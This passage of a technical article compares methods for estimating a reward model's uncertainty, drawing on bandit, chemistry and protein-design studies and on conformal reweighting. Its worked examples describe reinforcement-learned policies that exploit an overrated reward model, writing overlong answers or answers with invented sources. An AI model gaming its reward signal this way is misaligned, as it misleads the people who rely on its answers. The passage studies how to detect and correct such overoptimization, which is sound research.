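| Neural-linear | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 | 75.4 | 1.1 | 52.6 |
| Linear on raw inputs | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 61.9 | 1.6 | 57.9 |

The neural-linear method beat the greedy network on three of the five real datasets and by a wide margin on the wheel, so its exploration helped. But the linear model did almost as well on the wheel, and its average rank on the real datasets was better (13.9, compared with 17.4 to 22.4 for three versions of the neural-linear method). Much of the benefit seems to come from exact linear uncertainty rather than learned features.

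The linear model's result on the wheel also shows that good decisions do not imply good coverage. Rewards there jump from about 1 to 50 at the edge of a region, which no linear function of the coordinates can reproduce. But the learner only has to pick the right action in each quadrant, and it can do that with a badly wrong linear fit. In another simulation, where rewards were linear, Riquelme and colleagues found that a posterior that ignored correlations between weights had lower regret than the exact posterior. Low regret is therefore weak evidence that the intervals had the right coverage, which the benchmark did not measure.

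### How a trial corrects an overrated input

In the length example, a policy trained against the fixed head keeps writing answers of length 3, which have a true reward of −1, although answers of length 1 have a true reward of 1.

Suppose instead that a bandit chooses between the two lengths, always takes the one with the higher predicted reward, and observes the true reward each time. The first long answer lowers the fitted slope from 0.99 to 0.88. The slope is still positive, so the bandit keeps choosing long answers until, after 34 of them, the slope turns negative and the bandit switches to short ones. The rewards of short answers then push the slope back up. One long answer moves the slope as much as three short ones, so the bandit settles into writing one long answer for every three short ones. Its average true reward is then 0.5, compared with −1 for the fixed policy.

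Coverage gets worse over the same period. The interval for short answers was accurate before the bandit started. After 1,000 choices, both predictions are close to 0, with error bars of about 0.02 for short answers and 0.05 for long ones. The true rewards are 1 for short answers and −1 for long ones, which are 57 and 19 error bars away from the predictions. The new labels improved the policy by correcting the head's only slope, but no single slope fits both lengths.

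A bandit gets labels only for the actions it takes. If it overestimates an action's reward, it takes the action and the observed reward corrects the estimate, but if it underestimates the reward, it may never take that action again. Riquelme and colleagues describe a learner that gets stuck on one mediocre action. Its posterior becomes accurate for that action but stays close to the prior for the others, and the regret keeps growing. With a fixed reward model, overestimates are the bigger problem because the policy ends up writing mostly overrated answers, while underestimates only make it miss some good ones.

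Pessimism can therefore also make new labels less useful. A pessimistic policy avoids unfamiliar answers, so labels collected from it provide little information about the directions in which the error bar is widest. Correcting the reward model there requires sampling such answers on purpose, as a bandit does when it chooses options because their error bars are wide.

### Features that change under the regression

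Each round of network training invalidates the old Λ. Riquelme and colleagues avoided this problem by storing all past data. Duran-Martin and colleagues point out that memory then grows with the number of steps and computing time can grow with the square of that number, which is impractical for a system that runs indefinitely.

Zahavy and Mannor (2019), in *Neural Linear Bandits*, tested a learner that keeps only 100 past examples per action. On the shuttle data, they retrained the network every 400 steps. When the learner rebuilt its covariance from the stored examples alone, regret spiked after every retraining. The old covariance had recorded how often the learner had tried each action, and without that record the learner explored poor actions again from scratch.

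Their solution carries the old confidence over to the new features. After each retraining, an optimizer looks for a covariance that gives every stored input the same error bar as before. This removed most of the spikes. On the mushroom data, the total reward was 10,923 with this correction and a similar one for the mean, 7,613 with neither, and 10,880 when the learner stored everything. The corrections helped on eight of ten datasets and hurt on the other two. On the smartphone data, for example, the reward was 2,660 with them, 2,852 without them, and 3,644 with full storage.

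Keeping the old error bars is right only if they were accurate. Suppose the old features put answers with real sources and answers with invented sources at the same point, (1, 0), and the learner had labels for 100 well-sourced answers and one answer with invented sources. Both kinds had an error bar of 0.10. If retraining then moves the answers with invented sources to (1, 0.5), recomputing Λ from all the data would raise their error bar to 0.45, because only one of the labels is for such an answer. Matching keeps it at 0.10, a value based mostly on labels for well-sourced answers, even though the new features could have been used to correct it.

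Zahavy and Mannor derive the method by assuming that every version of the features satisfies realizability. They acknowledge that this assumption is probably unrealistic and that it weakens the reason for using a network, since a learner that already had such features would not need to learn new ones.

Other bandit experiments suggest that uncertainty about the backbone matters even when every choice gets a label. Duran-Martin and colleagues simulated a film recommender using 943 users' ratings of 20 films. The neural-linear method got less reward with two hidden layers than with one. They attribute this to overfitting in the feature extractor, whose uncertainty the method ignores. Their own method, which tracks uncertainty in a small subspace of all the network's weights, did best by a large margin. It also beat neural-linear learners on handwritten digits with each of three networks. However,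 a plain linear model also beat the neural-linear method on the films, so the learned features may simply have been poor. On the datasets from the earlier benchmark, most differences were within the error bars, and Duran-Martin and colleagues consider that benchmark too simple to separate the methods.

Zhu (2023), in *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems*, raises a related objection to last-layer uncertainty: much of the information about how a user and an item interact is lost before the last layer. Zhu's alternative design raised click-through rates by at least 9% in one large experiment and user ratings by at least 6% in another, compared with existing neural bandits. It also changed how the network combines user and item features, so better uncertainty may account for only part of the gain.

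### Bayesian optimization with language-model features

Bayesian optimization is closer to the reward-model setting, because it searches many candidates for inputs with high predictions. Chemists use it to choose molecules or reaction conditions when each experiment is expensive, and they update the model with each result before choosing the next experiment.

Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at LLMs for Material Discovery*, searched lists of candidate molecules for drugs, lasers, solar cells and flow batteries, using physics-inspired simulators instead of lab experiments. They froze a language model and fed its final embedding of each molecule to a small Bayesian neural network. Features from the general-purpose models T5, GPT-2 and Llama 2 tended to do worse than a standard 1,024-bit fingerprint that records which chemical fragments a molecule contains.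 Features from models pretrained on chemistry generally did better than either. Llama 2 was by far the largest model in the comparison, so scale did not make up for the lack of chemistry-specific pretraining.

They then let the features change by training a fresh set of LoRA weights at each step on the molecules tested so far, and applied the Laplace approximation to those weights and the head. This improved the search on most problems but made it worse for the chemistry model on solar cells, possibly because they used the same training settings everywhere.

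Ranković and Schwaller (2025), in *GOLLuM*, trained the features and the uncertainty together. They put a Gaussian process on a language model's embeddings and tuned both to maximise the marginal likelihood, which favours placing inputs with similar outcomes close together and those with different outcomes far apart. Their main test was a search for high-yield conditions for five versions of a common reaction, with 3,955 measured combinations in total. Each search started with ten results from the worse half and allowed 50 more experiments.

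The search found 24% of the top 5% of reactions with frozen T5 embeddings and 43% with tuned embeddings. Each product has about 40 top reactions, so the search found roughly 10 and 17 of them, while 50 random picks would find two or three. With a hand-designed reaction fingerprint, which was also frozen, the search found 38%. Most of the shortfall of the frozen T5 embeddings therefore came from the choice of features, and a smaller part came from freezing them.

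The arrangement of the embeddings may explain why. At the start, high-yield and low-yield reactions were mixed together in the frozen space. Nearby reactions had very different yields, which made it hard for a model to extrapolate from one to another. As labels arrived, tuning separated them, and reactions using iodides moved away from the lower-yielding ones using chlorides. Across 14 frozen representations, search success had a correlation of 0.92 with how smoothly yield varied over the feature space.

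The two chemistry papers got different results from tuning features first and adding uncertainty afterwards. Kristiadi and colleagues found that this usually beat frozen features, but in Ranković and Schwaller's comparison, frozen T5 features beat the same procedure on 85% of benchmarks. The frozen baselines had different heads (a Bayesian network in one paper, a Gaussian process in the other), and the tasks also differed. Whether tuning the backbone reliably helps depends on the uncertainty model on top.

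Joint training of features and uncertainty did well here, but Riquelme and colleagues found that it led to poor decisions in their bandit experiments because training stopped before the uncertainty estimates had converged. They concluded that separating the two tasks seemed to work better. A chemist who runs one experiment at a time has much longer to train the model between choices than an online recommender does.

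In both chemistry papers, a candidate that the model overrates uses up one experiment, and its label then corrects the model. The search also chooses from a fixed list, so it can't construct strange inputs as a language model can. Ranković and Schwaller measured the model's accuracy and how much probability it gave to measured yields, but neither paper checks how often the intervals contained the true values of the candidates the search picked.

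### Design without further experiments

Offline design allows no further experiments, so the search has to rely on a predictor trained on a fixed set of measured designs. Reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model similarly relies on a trained predictor without new labels.

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, respond to the lack of labels by making the predictor itself pessimistic, without an error bar. During training they start from known designs and change them step by step to raise the prediction, as the later search will do. They then add a penalty to the usual squared error:

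α · (average prediction on the searched designs − average prediction on the measured designs).

The penalty lowers predictions for the inputs the search is moving toward. Because it trains the whole network, it can in principle separate inputs that a frozen backbone maps to the same features. The earlier backbone has a single feature φ = a·x₁ + b·x₂, where x₁ marks real sources, x₂ marks invented ones, and a and b both start at 1. If the search proposes answers with invented sources, the penalty is α(b − a). Fitting the well-sourced training answers keeps a close to 1, but nothing constrains b, so training lowers b and with it the score of invented sources. If the backbone is frozen, a and b stay at 1, so the penalty is zero for any head.

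Training would still lower b if x₂ marked a new and better kind of answer. Without labels, the penalty can't distinguish an overrated design from a good one, so the method rejects some good designs to avoid bad ones. It also produces a cautious score without an interval, so it provides no coverage guarantee.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification for Protein Engineering* (Greenman, Amini and Yang, 2025) compared several uncertainty methods on protein datasets with different degrees of shift between training and test sequences, using both simple encodings and embeddings from a pretrained protein model. No method was best across all datasets, shifts and measures. In searches that received new labels, using uncertainty to choose sequences often failed to beat a greedy search, which chooses those with the highest predictions. A greedy search corrects its overestimates when it receives new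 labels, so uncertainty estimates have less to add.

### Reweighting old labels

Instead of collecting new labels, one can reweight the old ones, as Mittal and Gupta did to restore the coverage of their robot predictions. Fannjiang and colleagues extended weighted conformal calibration to feedback covariate shift, in which the new designs depend on the trained model.

The dependence matters because a different training set would have led to a different model and different designs, whereas ordinary weights compare two fixed distributions. Fannjiang and colleagues instead imagine swapping each training example with the new design. They calculate how likely the design procedure would have been to propose that example's input if it had learned from the new design and all the other examples. Dividing this by the input's original probability gives the example's weight. The resulting intervals have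 valid coverage even when the model is badly wrong, so the method doesn't need realizability.

For a large network, this would require retraining for every example and every possible label of the new design. A linear head on frozen features needs much less computation, because refitting a regression after swapping one example takes only a small correction to the matrix. But the procedure also requires working out what the policy would have done with each refitted head. That is easy if the policy picks from a list with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β), but infeasible if each head requires another run of reinforcement learning.

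RLHF allows a simpler version. The experimenter can set aside some labelled answers from the starting policy and keep them out of the training of both the reward model and the policy. The optimized policy then doesn't depend on those answers, so ordinary weights are valid. Each answer's weight is its probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the starting policy, and both can be computed from the language models. The labels must be scores on a common scale or differences from a reference answer, for the reasons given earlier about Bradley-Terry rewards.

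The difficulty is how few of the old answers resemble the new ones. Best-of-n shows this exactly. Selection makes an answer at rank u more likely by a factor of nuⁿ⁻¹, so this is its weight, and the weights average 1. Their mean square is

∫₀¹ n²u²ⁿ⁻² du = n²/(2n − 1).

By a standard rule of thumb, N weighted examples are worth about N divided by the mean squared weight. For 10,000 labelled answers, this gives:

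| n | Mean squared weight | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 975 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 199 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 20 |
| 12,500 | 6,250 | 1.6 |

At n = 100, the interval would still be reasonably precise. At n = 12,500, the number of answers Yang and colleagues sampled for each prompt, it would usually be infinite, which gives no false assurance but is useless in practice. Conformal calibration reserves a share of the total weight for the new answer, whose error is unknown and could be arbitrarily large. If that share is above 10%, a 90% interval has to be infinite to guarantee its coverage. With 10,000 labelled answers and n = 12,500, this happens about 91% of the time.

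Reinforcement learning can reduce the effective number of labels even faster. If the predicted rewards of the starting policy's answers are Gaussian with standard deviation s, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β has a mean squared weight of exp(s²/β²). With s = 1 and β = 0.5, this is about 55, so 10,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 183. Halving β to 0.25 raises the mean squared weight to almost 9 million and reduces the effective sample size to about 0.001. With β = 0.05, the value used in the AdvPO experiments on human preferences, the exponent would be 400. Real reward distributions have thinner upper tails than a Gaussian, which limits the weights, but no realistic number of old labels could make up for weights near this size.

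Labelling new answers selected by the policy is far more efficient than reweighting old labels. At n = 100, labelling 199 selected answers gives about as precise an interval as reweighting 10,000 ordinary ones. At n = 12,500, two selected answers are more informative than all 10,000, and nine are enough for a finite 90% interval. Each new label requires the policy to generate n candidates, which takes more compute but no extra human work. Knowing the density ratio is therefore most useful when the policy has shifted only a little, since reweighting becomes less efficient as n grows.

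Coverage obtained this way applies only to the policy that wrote the labelled answers. In the simplest case, the experimenter finishes optimizing, then labels a fresh sample and uses it only to set the interval. If the experimenter alternates between labelling and training, the rounds again depend on each other, which is the problem Guo, Prinster and colleagues address.

### What new labels can and cannot repair

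New labels can correct the head, as they did for the bandit in the length example, and also the width of the interval. In the feature-collapse example, the optimized policy writes 50 answers with invented sources for every one with real sources, and both kinds get the same prediction and error bar. Nearly every prediction is therefore 1.99 too high. Conformal calibration on a labeled sample of these answers would replace the usual multiplier of 1.96 with about 20, and the interval would run from −1 to 2.98.

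This interval contains the true reward of both kinds of answer, so coverage is restored. But the interval is still the same for both kinds, so no pessimism coefficient can make the policy prefer one to the other.

Refitting the head doesn't separate well-sourced answers from invented ones either. With 100 labels for each, the head predicts 0 for both, and the error bar falls to 0.07. If the regression also estimates the noise, as in the method of Riquelme and colleagues, it counts the difference between the two groups as noise, so the estimated noise variance doubles from 1 to 2 and the error bar becomes 0.10. The true rewards of 1 and −1 are then each ten error bars from the prediction. More labels of both kinds would only narrow the error bar, without correcting the prediction.

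The same 200 labels do contain the information the backbone would need to distinguish the two groups, since one group scores 1 and the other −1. Retraining the backbone on these labels could move the groups apart, as tuning moved the iodides away from the chlorides. The labels can repair the features only if training updates the backbone, and Λ must then be recomputed.

The new labels also have to be accurate enough to show where the reward model is wrong. Measuring a reaction's yield can provide such labels, but labels from people who don't check sources would lower the reward model's estimated uncertainty without correcting its mistake.
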